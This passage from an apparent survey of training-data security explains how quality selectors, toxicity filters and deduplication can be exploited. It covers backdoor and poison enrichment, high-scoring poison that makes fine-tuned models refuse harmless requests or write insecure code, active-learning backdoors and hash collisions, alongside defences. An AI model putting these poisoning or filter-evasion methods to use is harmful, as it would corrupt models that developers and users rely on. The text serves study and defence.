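If the poison instead scored half a standard deviation lower than the clean pages, the factors would be 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. In both cases a stricter threshold amplifies the effect of the score difference, so it helps the developer if the poison scores lower than the clean pages but increases the poison's share if it scores higher.

The main objection to worrying about enrichment, which the last column illustrates, is that filtering never adds a poisoned document. The strictest threshold in the example more than triples the share of poison but leaves only 34 of the 1,000 poisoned pages. If an attack succeeds once the model has been trained on a certain number of poisoned documents, strict filtering makes the attack harder. The attacker would have to plant about 360 pages at the loosest threshold and about 7,400 at the strictest to get 250 through,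 the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments.

Concentrating the poison did not help in those experiments either. When 10% to 50% of the examples in a batch were poisoned, the German-language backdoor took more poisoned examples to work. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and dense batches provide fewer updates for the same amount of poison. An attacker on the open web is unlikely to reach such densities.

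The objection is strongest for a developer who trains on everything that passes the filter. Many developers have more filtered text than they need and train on part of it. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments used 260 billion tokens, which is less than 2% of FineWeb. If a developer always trains on K documents, the number of poisoned ones among them is

K × r × E

A developer who draws those K documents from a filtered corpus instead of the raw crawl therefore trains on E times as many poisoned documents, so enrichment affects their number as well as their share.

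For backdoors with a trigger, the number of poisoned examples has mattered more than their share of the dataset, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The same was true, before instruction tuning, of the company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted in pretraining data. The evidence that share matters comes from fine-tuning, where the datasets are smaller and selection can be very strict.

### Harmful records that a selector prefers

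To teach a model to follow instructions, developers fine-tune it on pairs of instructions and responses. They collect these pairs from public datasets, language models and commercial suppliers, and often use an automatic selector that scores every pair and keeps only those with the highest scores. In *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, published in October 2026, a team from Sun Yat-sen University and Huawei studied what happens when one supplier writes harmful pairs designed to score highly.

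The supplier in this study can't change the selector or see which records it picks, but can run a copy of it or a similar model. He generates several versions of each harmful record and submits the one that scores highest. A high-scoring version is useful to him only if training on it still produces the bad behaviour.

The researchers tested poison meant to make a model refuse harmless requests, state falsehoods as fact, or write insecure code. About 6% to 10% of the records in the main tests were poison, and the selectors kept the top 15% of records. The table shows results for the selectors IFD, which favours difficult records, and DEITA and AlpaGasus, which are meant to measure quality.

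| Harm | Selector | Enrichment factor | Change in the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | IFD | 6.07 | Refusals rose from 0% to 94% |
| Refusing harmless requests | DEITA | 0.93 | Refusals rose from 0% to 1% |
| False facts | DEITA | 3.64 | Truthfulness score fell by 7.2 points |
| False facts | AlpaGasus | 0.20 | Truthfulness score fell by 0.3 points |
| Insecure code | DEITA | 6.67 | Insecure answers rose from 0% to 57% |
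| Insecure code | IFD | 0 | Not trained |

With a budget of 15%, the highest possible enrichment factor is 6.67. DEITA selected all 93 insecure code records, which made up 42% of the resulting training set. Choosing among versions made a large difference. Without it, IFD's enrichment factor for the refusal records was only 1.21. The models' scores on general tests of knowledge and programming hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the attack.

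None of these selectors is safe in general. DEITA was nearly neutral towards the refusal records and selected all of the insecure code, while IFD did the reverse. Scoring with a stronger model increased the selection of false facts. IFD's enrichment factor for them rose from 2.84 with the smallest scoring model to 7.04 with the largest, which had 32 billion parameters.

The researchers also made selection stricter by cutting the share of records they kept. For three vulnerable combinations of selector and harm, enrichment rose steadily as that share fell from 40% to 10%, as in the bell-curve example. Below 10%, the trend was less regular.

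A supplier doesn't need a large part of the pool to gain a sizeable share of the selected data. When selection kept the top 5%, reducing the poison from 10% of the pool to 1% raised the enrichment factor from 7.04 to 10.78, partly because the poisoned records competed less with one another for places. Poison's share of the selected data still fell, to about 11%.

### Fewer false records, more damage

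The study also has some evidence that the share of false records can matter more than their number. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 825 records that IFD had selected, of which 200 (24%) were false. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 6.2 points. When they used the whole pool of 5,500 records, of which 500 (9%) were false, the score fell by 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

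In a further run, the researchers replaced the 200 false records that IFD had selected with 200 picked at random, keeping the training set the same size. The score fell by 5.5 points with either set. IFD therefore seems to have lowered the score by letting in so many false records, not by selecting the most harmful ones. Both comparisons are small, with three runs per condition in the first and one in the second, and the researchers don't treat the extra damage from concentration as a proven causal effect.

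The results may differ because clean data contradicts some kinds of poison and not others. Ordinary text almost never contains an attacker's trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken a backdoor. But a model poisoned to refuse harmless requests also sees many clean examples of answering them, so the proportion of clean examples should matter. Statements about common misconceptions are somewhere in between. Nobody has tested this explanation directly across the attacks.

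### A second selector as a defence

CONCERT, a defence proposed in the utility-hijacking paper, does not need to recognise harmful content. It first checks whether a selector has picked one supplier's records more often than chance would explain. This check works well against a single attacker but poorly when the attacker spreads records over several accounts. With six suppliers, it detected the attack in 48% of trials for false facts and 34% for insecure code, and in fewer with a stricter correction for false alarms. It can also flag an honest supplier whose records are picked often because they are good.

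The other part of CONCERT uses two selectors. The software picks a second selector whose ranking agrees as little as possible with the first one's, and gives each record the worse of its two ranks:

g(record) = max(rank from selector 1, rank from selector 2)

The best record has the lowest rank, and the developer keeps the records with the lowest g, so a poisoned record has to rank well with both selectors. For insecure code, the enrichment factor fell from 6.67 to 0, and the fine-tuned model wrote no insecure answers in the test. For false facts, the enrichment factor fell from 3.59 to 0.67 and the damage to truthfulness fell by 75%, though about one in ten of the false records were still selected.

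Switching entirely to the safer selector would also have blocked most of the poison, but it would have discarded more good data. CONCERT kept 96% of the clean records that the first selector rated highly for facts and 90% for code, compared with 51% and 60% when switching entirely.

The researchers then assumed that the attacker knew both selectors and chose among his versions accordingly. The insecure code still wasn't selected, and the factor for false facts rose only from 0.44 to 0.56, compared with 1.64 for the first selector alone on the same pool. This attacker could choose only from existing versions, so one who wrote new records to pass both selectors might do better.

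### Choosing which images people should label

Active learning reduces human labelling. From a pool of unlabelled examples, people label only those for which the model's predictions are least certain, and the model then trains on them. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* that an attacker can plant a backdoor by making the model's predictions uncertain on poisoned images.

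The attacker adds a faint trigger pattern to images of one class and keeps their correct labels, so labellers see nothing wrong. He then makes small changes to each image, such as blurring or brightening it, and keeps the version that confuses the model most. In the experiments, 0.5% or 1% of the pool was poisoned, and people labelled 10% of it in ten rounds.

Zhi and colleagues report that the model selected up to 95.8% of the poisoned images in tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Random selection picked about 9% of them, close to the expected 10%.

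With a labelling budget of 10% of the pool, a survival rate of 95.8% gives an enrichment factor of 9.6, so the poison grows from 0.5% of the pool to about 4.8% of the labelled images. The model picked nearly all the poisoned images in the first round, when people labelled only 1% of the pool, so almost half of that first batch was poison. An attentive team might have noticed, since the poisoned images all came from one class.

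In this setting, the backdoor worked on 48% of test images with the trigger, compared with 16% under random selection. The best result in other settings was 94%, but a second type of trigger was mostly ineffective.

Selection can also concentrate bad data without an attacker. Some methods keep the examples on which a model makes the largest errors, because it seems to have the most to learn from them, but wrong labels also cause large errors. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, found that such methods kept subsets in which 77% to 87% of the labels were wrong, compared with 25% in a random subset. They propose training three models briefly, ranking the examples by difficulty under each, and keeping those with an average rank near the middle. Mislabelled images tend to be hard for all three models,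 so this tends to exclude them. On noisy data, the method gave 3.8 to 11.3 points more accuracy than random selection. They did not test it against poison that an attacker had adapted to it.

Other selection methods measure how far each example is from the average. Acharya, Sanghavi and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data*, point out that an attacker can move an average any distance with one extreme outlier. They instead use the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the examples. It stays stable as long as less than half of the data is corrupt.

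### What a published recipe gives away

The utility-hijacking and active-learning attacks both require the attacker to score his own data. Anyone can do this with the public filters of FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma 3.

Graf and colleagues tested whether this helps someone who plants comments. They had the language model GPT-4.1 write comments with goals such as making a false scientific claim, slandering a public figure, or misstating which company had built a model. They put each comment into a simulated web page, ran the page through text extraction and Dolma 3's filters, and gave GPT-4.1 the results so it could improve the comment. The comments did not become significantly more likely to survive over successive rounds.

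This is probably because the filters score whole pages, so the wording of a short comment matters little. The false claims didn't stop the comments from passing the filters either. One comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and its page scored about 300 times the quality threshold for its topic.

Attackers who control a whole page have more to gain from published recipes. In the test of tarpit layouts, punctuation at the end of paragraphs got most of the nonsense pages past FineWeb's filters, and FineWeb's punctuation rule is public. Someone who plants comments could also use public filters to choose which pages to comment on instead of which words to write, but Graf and colleagues did not test this. They also leave open how much an attacker could gain from everything that open projects disclose, including their exact data sources.

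Secrecy helps more when an attacker can't find a good substitute for the secret model. The active-learning attack needed the exact model. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the images using a model with a different architecture, or one with the same architecture trained from different starting weights, the target model selected them no more often than random selection did. Models of similar accuracy assign high uncertainty to different images.

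Substitutes worked much better for instruction data. The researchers shaped false facts with an 8-billion-parameter model, and these reached an enrichment factor of 7.07 against a 32-billion-parameter model, about the same as when the larger model did all the scoring. Both models belong to the Qwen3 family, so the attack might work less well against an unrelated selector. Still, the result suggests that a company can't rely on keeping its quality model secret if similar models are freely available.

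The argument for secrecy is that it at least forces the attacker to guess. He can't check whether his pages pass the filters before publishing them, and he can't easily find out afterwards. A closed developer can also change a threshold without telling anyone.

But secrecy also shuts out researchers who look for weaknesses. Graf and colleagues could estimate the survival of planted comments because Dolma 3's filters are public, and Zhang and colleagues could find a tarpit page in FineWeb because Hugging Face had released the corpus. Outsiders cannot run the same checks on commercial labs' data. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to if closed pipelines use rules like those of C4 and Gopher, which have been public for years.

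On present evidence, publishing hand-written rules gives little help to attackers who plant comments and more to attackers who have their own websites. Publishing the exact weights of a model that selects data is riskier, at least for active learning.

Developers could also make the selection less predictable. Zhi and colleagues suggest choosing at random among several selection rules, or combining them, so that an attacker can't tailor his data to a fixed rule. A developer could then publish the method and keep only the random choices secret, much as cryptographers publish an algorithm but not the key. Picking part of the data at random, regardless of score, would limit enrichment further but also let in more of the poor text that the filters are meant to remove.

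## Can toxicity filters be evaded, or used to remove other people's content?

Safety filters remove harmful pages, whereas quality filters select good ones. An attacker can write harmful text that a safety filter misses, or make someone else's harmless page look harmful so that the filter removes it.

### How safety filters decide

The simplest safety filter is a word list like C4's, which removes any page that contains a listed word. The list was first meant to keep bad words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). It includes "sex", which also appears in medical and legal text.

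A toxicity classifier scores the text instead. For *Dolma*, the Allen Institute trained one classifier for hate and another for obscene or sexual content, both on a public set of labelled comments. The team tried a strict threshold and a lenient one meant to limit data loss.

Address blocklists remove pages by their web address, without checking the text. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes one called UT1, which schools use to control internet access. Its maintainer updates it two or three times a week, with entries from people and robots. The adult section has about 3.7 million records.

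Some unsafe-image detectors use CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. The detector included with the image generator Stable Diffusion compares each picture with a list of unsafe concepts and flags it if it is too similar to any of them.

Some newer filters remove text that contains dangerous knowledge, regardless of its tone. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built one for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. It checks each document for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and sends any document with at least two of them to a trained classifier. For the pretraining text of their two main filtered models, they skipped the classifier and dropped every such document, 8.42% of the total. The models showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, although they could still use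 dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

Anthropic has tested a filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every document with a small language model, removed those above a threshold, and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the knowledge the test could detect. Scores for science, general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

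The other two thirds may come from documents the filter missed, or from ordinary science that helps with the questions. The Anthropic team had no labelled web pages for counting the misses, so it compared classifiers on documents written by language models. The classifier that scored best on these documents made the filter worse when the team added it as a second step. A model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the weapons test than one trained on unfiltered text. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents.

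### What the filters miss

Many attackers do not need to evade a safety filter, because false claims and product recommendations can be written without toxic content. Evasion matters when the poisoned text is itself harmful, such as hate speech or answers to dangerous requests.

Toxicity filters miss a lot of harmful text that nobody has tried to disguise. In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025), two experts labeled 491 web pages. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, caught 51% of the toxic ones. HateBERT, a language model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, caught 29% in a different test, labeled by GPT-4o.

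Both results partly reflect the team's broad definition of toxicity, which covers misinformation, self-harm and crime as well as hate and sexual content. After the team trained HateBERT on these categories, it caught 78%. Another classifier's detection rate rose only from 79% to 81% when it processed 1,024 tokens of each page instead of 512.

The team also had GPT-4o judge a million pages from each of three sources. The table shows the share it considered toxic.

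| Type of harm | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Misinformation and other ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| All toxic pages | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

C4 and FineWeb contain much less sexual material than the raw crawl, but a larger share of misinformation. Part of this increase comes from causes other than safety filters, such as quality filters that remove many shopping pages and so raise the share of everything else. The figures are rough, because GPT-4o found only 57% of the pages that experts had placed in the ideological category.

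Deliberate disguise should make detection harder still. *ToxiFrench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting toxic French, lists several ways to express hostility without abusive words. These include "deceptive benevolence", a hateful proposal made in a polite and reasonable tone, and dog whistles, phrases whose hateful meaning only insiders recognise. A word list can't match a word the writer avoids, or one broken up by invisible characters. But *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), which classifies types of coded language, points out that vulnerable people also use coded language to protect themselves. A filter that learned the codes could remove their writing too.

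*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough measure of what filters miss. The researchers tested two word lists and two toxicity classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl. They then ran three guardrails, models that check a chatbot's inputs or outputs, on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. One guardrail classed 2,948 of these (1.1%) as toxic or demeaning, the kind of harm that most of the filters target.

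The true number may be much lower, since guardrails make mistakes too. In a sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so it probably makes them look less reliable than they are.

An attacker could also split harmful material across several documents, each harmless by itself. These filters score each document separately, so they cannot detect the split. This is inferred from the filters' design, not shown by an experiment. The attacker would still need the model to combine the pieces.

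Text can also avoid a filter by appearing in a source that developers trust. Zhang, Rando and colleagues note that the OLMo developers did not filter Wikipedia articles for toxicity. A hateful edit made just before a Wikipedia snapshot would therefore not have gone through a toxicity filter.

### Getting somebody else's page removed

A filter that accepts or rejects whole pages can drop a page because of text that its author did not write. An attacker could exploit this by commenting on an article with a word on the filter's blocklist. C4's pipeline converts the whole page to text, including comments, so the filter would remove the article because of that one word.

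This follows from the rule, but Graf and colleagues tested only comments meant to get into a corpus, not comments meant to get a page removed. Their results suggest that the first steps of such an attack would work, since most planted comments survived text extraction. The damage would be limited, because few of the crawled pages had comments. An attacker could hardly erase a whole subject this way, but might remove much of a particular blog or forum if its moderators left the comments up.

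Whether a comment can get a page removed depends on how the filter handles long pages. If a classifier gives a long article a single score, a short comment may barely change it. But when Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective API, they split pages into 500-character pieces and used the highest score, so a single abusive comment could determine a page's score. With the biology word list of O'Brien and colleagues, two listed terms in a comment would be enough to get the page removed. Where they also used a classifier, it might keep the page.

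Manipulating a blocklist of web addresses could do more damage, because one entry can remove a whole site. An attacker might report a rival's site as pornographic, or post explicit material on a site that accepts user content and wait for a crawler to find it. Success would depend on how carefully the maintainer checks new entries. This argument, too, is based on how the lists work, not on a demonstrated attack.

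Even by accident, a few false entries in a blocklist can remove a lot of content. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that the list of about 4.6 million addresses used to filter RefinedWeb, another web corpus, wrongly blocked fewer than 100 domains. These domains included blogging platforms and pop culture news sites with thousands of pages each, and they made up a significant part of everything the list removed.

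A third route uses strings that mark benchmark data. Some benchmark authors put a unique string in their files and ask developers to exclude any document that contains it, so that models don't train on the test answers. Anyone can copy such a string into a comment or forum post, and a developer who follows the rule would then drop the whole page, including what other people wrote. This is again an inference from the rule, and the attack would have no effect on a developer who ignores the strings.

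A filter that removes pages containing test questions would be open to the same abuse and would also remove many legitimate pages. Dodge and colleagues found that 53.6% of the sentences in one benchmark built from Wikipedia appeared word for word in C4.

An attacker may also get a page removed by making it look like a copy of another, but that exploits deduplication, not safety filters.

### Making a harmless picture look unsafe

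For images, Carlini and colleagues demonstrated part of such an attack as an extension of their work on expired domains. They left the target pictures unchanged and poisoned the model that the safety filter uses.

The researchers chose ten harmless pictures. For each one, they found 1,000 entries in LAION-400M with captions that the dataset's metadata marked as unsafe and images hosted on domains that anyone could buy. The domains would have cost less than $1,000 in total. On a private copy of the dataset, the researchers replaced each set of 1,000 images with the corresponding harmless picture, then trained a CLIP model on the result.

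CLIP learns to give a picture and its caption similar representations. Having seen the harmless picture 1,000 times with unsafe captions, the new model placed it close to unsafe text. Stable Diffusion's filter computes, for each concept c on its list,

cos(representation of the picture, representation of c)

and flags the picture if any of these values exceeds a threshold. With the poisoned model behind it, the filter flagged nine of the ten pictures.

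The researchers did not show that a pipeline would drop these pictures from a training corpus. Stable Diffusion's filter normally checks images the generator has produced, so the attack could remove training data only if a developer cleaned the data with a filter built on the poisoned CLIP model. Even then, it would affect only the pictures the attacker had chosen. An attacker might target a logo or a well-known photograph, which such a filter could remove wherever it appeared.

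### How much filters remove by accident

Safety filters exclude a lot of harmless text even without an attacker. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version built without its word list. They estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model based on tweets, which may be less accurate on web pages. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English.

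They also grouped 100,000 removed documents by topic. Only 31% were in groups that were largely sexual, while other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a sample of 50, 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

Filters that weren't designed for safety can have similar effects. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, studied DataComp's CLIP filter. Captions with words such as "transgender" or "lesbian" passed less often than those with other identity words. In 11,000 pictures where Amazon's software detected one face, it labelled 42.1% more faces as male than as female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Many images from sexually explicit websites passed both DataComp's unsafe-image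 filter and the CLIP filter.

In the broadest comparison, *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested seven filters on Common Crawl. They looked up the people named in each text and counted how many mentions each filter removed. They use "post-colonial" to mean people from outside the West or from certain minorities within it, such as African Americans.

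| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| List of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men from the same group, apart from one tie. Some of this gap reflects real sexual content, since the occupation these filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. The two quality classifiers removed more mentions of men, but they can't replace a safety filter, because the one based on Wikipedia kept at least 90% of the sentences that the other filters flagged as harmful.

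The later study by Stranisci and colleagues found that two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences in their sample of 500. It also found that C4's word list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they are not removal rates for the web as a whole.

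### Telling an attack from an accident

When a filter removes a page for a listed word, the result looks the same whether the author used the word innocently or an attacker planted it. Outsiders can seldom check which happened, because they usually see only the text that the developer kept. Dodge and colleagues could measure what C4's word list removed only because a version of C4 made without the list existed. In their survey, Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filtering harmful content in the reports for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

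Attacks that get pages removed are hardest to notice when they target communities whose text filters already remove often. Suppose an attacker plants a word from a filter's blocklist on 50 random pages of a 1,000-page site. If the filter normally removes 6.2% of the site's pages, expected removals rise from 62 to about 109. That increase stands out because chance alone would typically shift the count by about 8. At the 42% removal rate for African American English, expected removals rise from 420 to about 449, which is harder to notice because chance alone would typically shift the count by about 16. The variation would probably be larger on a real site, because pages on the same site tend to resemble one another.

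A developer could make such attacks easier to find by logging each removed page's web address and crawl date, the filter that removed it, and the word or passage that triggered the filter. A sudden rise in removals from one site, all triggered by text in its comments, would be suspicious. The developer could then remove the comments and run the filter again. If the pages now pass, the comments caused the removals, although an abusive commenter with no interest in training data could have the same effect.

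The RefinedWeb team found its wrongly blocked domains with a simple version of this method. It ran the blocklist on 832 million pages, which matched 6.04 million of them (0.73%), and counted the matches for each domain. A few large sites stood out, and the team inspected by hand every domain with more than 4,000 matches. A blog with 50 pages would never reach that threshold. To protect small sites, a developer would have to compare each site's removal rate with its own rate in earlier crawls, and even then a handful of removed pages could easily be chance.

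## Can deduplication be made to keep poison or delete the wrong documents?

Unlike quality and toxicity filters, which score each document by itself, deduplication compares documents with one another, so whether a page stays in the corpus can depend on text that a stranger published on another site. An attacker can get poison past deduplication by writing documents that don't match any others, or get someone else's page removed by publishing text that matches it.

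### How deduplication finds copies

The simplest deduplication method is exact matching by hash. CCNet, a pipeline that Meta used for its Llama models, applies it line by line. Changing one word prevents a match, and harmless changes are common on the web. In *LSHBloom*, Khan, Underwood and colleagues (2025) give the example of an article whose text differs slightly when extracted from HTML and from a PDF. They cite estimates that 14% to 52% of the documents in large web corpora are near-duplicates.

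To find near-duplicates, the software needs a measure of overlap. FineWeb's pipeline turns each document into the set of its 5-grams, which are all the runs of five consecutive words. The overlap of documents A and B is the number of 5-grams they share, divided by the number that appear in either:

s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

MinHash estimates s without comparing the full sets. A hash function gives every 5-gram an effectively random number, and the software stores only the smallest number for each document. Every 5-gram in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two stored numbers match only if that 5-gram is in both documents, which happens with probability s. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a fingerprint of many numbers.

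Comparing the fingerprints of every pair would still take too long for billions of documents. The software therefore divides each fingerprint into b bands of k hashes, and treats two documents as candidates if they agree on a whole band. The chance of this follows in four steps:

- All k hashes in a given band agree with probability s^k.
- At least one of them disagrees with probability 1 − s^k.
- All b bands contain a disagreement with probability (1 − s^k)^b.
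- At least one band agrees completely with probability 1 − (1 − s^k)^b.

For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used 112 hashes in 14 bands of 8, with the aim of catching documents that are at least 75% similar. The formula gives these chances:

| Overlap s | A given band agrees | At least one of 14 bands agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.007% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 5.3% |
| 0.6 | 1.7% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 77% |
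| 0.8 | 17% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 99.96% |

The settings only approximate the 75% target. They miss nearly a quarter of pairs with exactly 75% overlap and match a fifth of pairs with 60% overlap. More hashes would make the cut-off sharper, but Penedo and colleagues accepted the uncertainty to use less computing and storage.

FineWeb's pipeline accepts every such match as a duplicate. It also links matches together, so if A and B both match C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. It then keeps one document per cluster, picked at random. Before removing anything, the pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one candidate into the other, and it accepts the match only if the two are close enough.

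A Bloom filter saves memory when deduplication software has to keep track of billions of items. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store an item, the software applies several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. If all the bits for a new item are already 1, the software treats the item as a duplicate and deletes it. This method never misses a duplicate of a stored item, but it sometimes deletes an original because other items happened to set the same bits.

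The Dolma pipeline uses a Bloom filter to find repeated paragraphs. The DCLM pipeline uses one to check short runs of words, and drops a paragraph or document if too many of its runs have appeared before. Khan and colleagues use a Bloom filter for each MinHash band. They calculate that this would shrink the index for 10 billion documents from 46 terabytes to 590 gigabytes, while adding a one in 10 billion chance of mistaking a new document for a copy.

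Embedding similarity is looser than any of these methods. A neural network turns each document or picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and two items count as duplicates if the cosine between their embeddings is above a threshold. This can catch paraphrases and cropped photographs. It is less practical for text than for images, because running a language model on every document takes a lot of compute.

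### Poison with nothing to match

Deduplication does little against a generator that produces new text for every request, such as Poison Fountain. All 14 of its captures in Common Crawl were distinct, as were 98.0% of the 2,000 responses that Zhang and colleagues collected directly from the service. Pages from the tarpit Nepenthes were almost as varied.

The blogger's home-made tarpit reused its pages, serving one of them at 13 addresses, so its 179 captures held only 55 distinct documents. The near-duplicate step in the team's reconstruction of FineWeb removed 17 of the 55, and no other FineWeb step removed any. That result overstates what deduplication would achieve in practice, because the 55 documents come from six monthly snapshots and FineWeb deduplicates each snapshot separately.

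Poison that copies most of another document can also escape MinHash. Changing one word alters the five 5-grams that contain it. If every twentieth word of a long document differs from the original, a quarter of its 5-grams change, the overlap drops to 0.75/1.25 = 0.6, and the chance of a match is 21%. If every tenth word differs, half of its 5-grams change, the overlap is one third, and the chance is 0.2%.

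A large batch of similar pages is easier to catch than you would expect from these figures for single pairs. Suppose an attacker plants 250 pages that each take two thirds of their 5-grams from a shared template and are otherwise unique. Any two pages then overlap by 50% and have only a 5.3% chance of matching. But each page has 249 others to match, and it will usually match at least one if all eight of its hashes in some band come from the template. The probability of that is (2/3)⁸, or 3.9%, for any one band and 43% for at least one of the 14 bands. On average, a little over 100 of the 250 pages would fall into clusters, and deduplication would keep only one page per cluster, so the attacker would lose about 40% of the poison.

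Planted comments avoid even this loss, since deduplicating whole documents did not change the estimate by Graf and colleagues. Dolma 3's later pass for repeated passages would probably miss the comments too, because it looks for repeats of at least 500 bytes and a 37-word comment takes up only about 220. An attacker could post the same comment on thousands of pages without triggering the pass, unless the surrounding text was also the same.

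### Pushing out somebody else's page

An attacker can get a page deleted from the training data by planting a copy of it, and how easily depends on how the deduplication software handles duplicates. Some pipelines delete every copy. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) note in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that this is simpler to implement than keeping one copy, and that developers have used both methods. If the pipeline deletes every copy, an attacker can remove an article from the corpus completely by republishing it once, provided that a crawler captures the copy and it passes the earlier filters.

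Deduplication that keeps one document from each group of near-copies may keep the attacker's version. If an attacker plants nine near-copies of an article and FineWeb's pipeline picks one of the ten at random, the original has a 10% chance of staying. The planted copies can change the article's key figure and still count as near-copies, because in a long article this alters only a handful of 5-grams and the overlap stays far above 0.9.

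Random choice doesn't increase the attacker's share, though. Without deduplication, nine of the ten versions in the corpus would be his, and with it, the one remaining version is his nine times out of ten. What he gains is the chance that a model never sees the original at all. He gains more from a rule that favours his copy predictably, because a single copy is then enough:

- **First come, first kept.** With a Bloom filter, the first copy that the software processes stays and later ones go. The attacker benefits if his page happens to come earlier in the processing order.
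- **Newest first.** In their abandoned attempt to deduplicate all of FineWeb's snapshots together, Penedo and colleagues started with the most recent one and worked backwards. A copy planted this year would have displaced an original from 2015.
- **Best source first.** Beam's pipeline removes the copy with the lower rank, which depends on the priority of its source and the quality of the document. A copy on an unknown blog should lose to an original from a preferred source. Between two ordinary web pages, the quality score decides, and an attacker can try to raise that.

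The order of the steps also matters. If toxicity filtering comes after deduplication, as *Dolma* describes, an attacker could add one abusive sentence to a near-copy of a legitimate document. If deduplication keeps the near-copy and removes the original, the toxicity filter might then drop the near-copy, and neither version would reach the corpus.

In FineWeb's clustering, a planted page that matches two separate articles joins them into one cluster, and the pipeline then removes two of the three pages. The articles must already be fairly alike, because if each overlaps the planted page by 75%, they must overlap each other by at least 50%. A chain of several planted pages could in principle link articles that share nothing.

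All of these attacks follow from the deduplication rules, but nobody appears to have tested one on a text corpus. Removing each page would take a lot of work, so the attacks better suit someone with a short list of target pages than someone who wants to remove a whole subject from the corpus.

### Forcing a match between different pictures

When deduplication keeps a near-copy in place of the original, most of the original's content stays in the corpus. A collision, in which two different items have the same hash, could replace the original with something unrelated. Finding a second file with a given cryptographic hash is not feasible. Perceptual hashes are much weaker because they have to tolerate small changes.

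In *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020) attacked three simple perceptual hashes and several based on neural networks. One of the simple ones, aHash, shrinks a picture to a small grey grid and records which pixels are brighter than average. Most of the calculation is smooth, so an attacker can work out how a small change in each pixel affects the hash, and adjust the picture step by step until its hash matches the target's.

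The tests used pairs of photographs from ImageNet and counted an attack as successful only if the two hashes matched exactly. For hashes of 256 bits, the attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of pairs, depending on the hash. The rate of accidental matches was 0.2% for aHash and rounded to zero for the others. The changes to the images were small, though more visible for the simple hashes than for the neural ones. The attacker knew the hash function in these tests, which is realistic because the simple ones are open source and have no secret part.

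Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer describe a website that keeps a list of hashes of banned pictures. An attacker uploads a picture that moderators will ban, altered so that its hash matches that of a harmless picture, and the site then removes the harmless one wherever it appears. An image pipeline that deduplicates by perceptual hash has the same weakness, but Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer did not try the attack on a training corpus.

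### Attacks that learn from repeated answers

Bloom filters and MinHash rely on random choices, and their error rates hold only for inputs that don't depend on those choices. Several mathematical papers study an attacker who doesn't know the random seed but can submit items, see the answers and use them to choose the next item.

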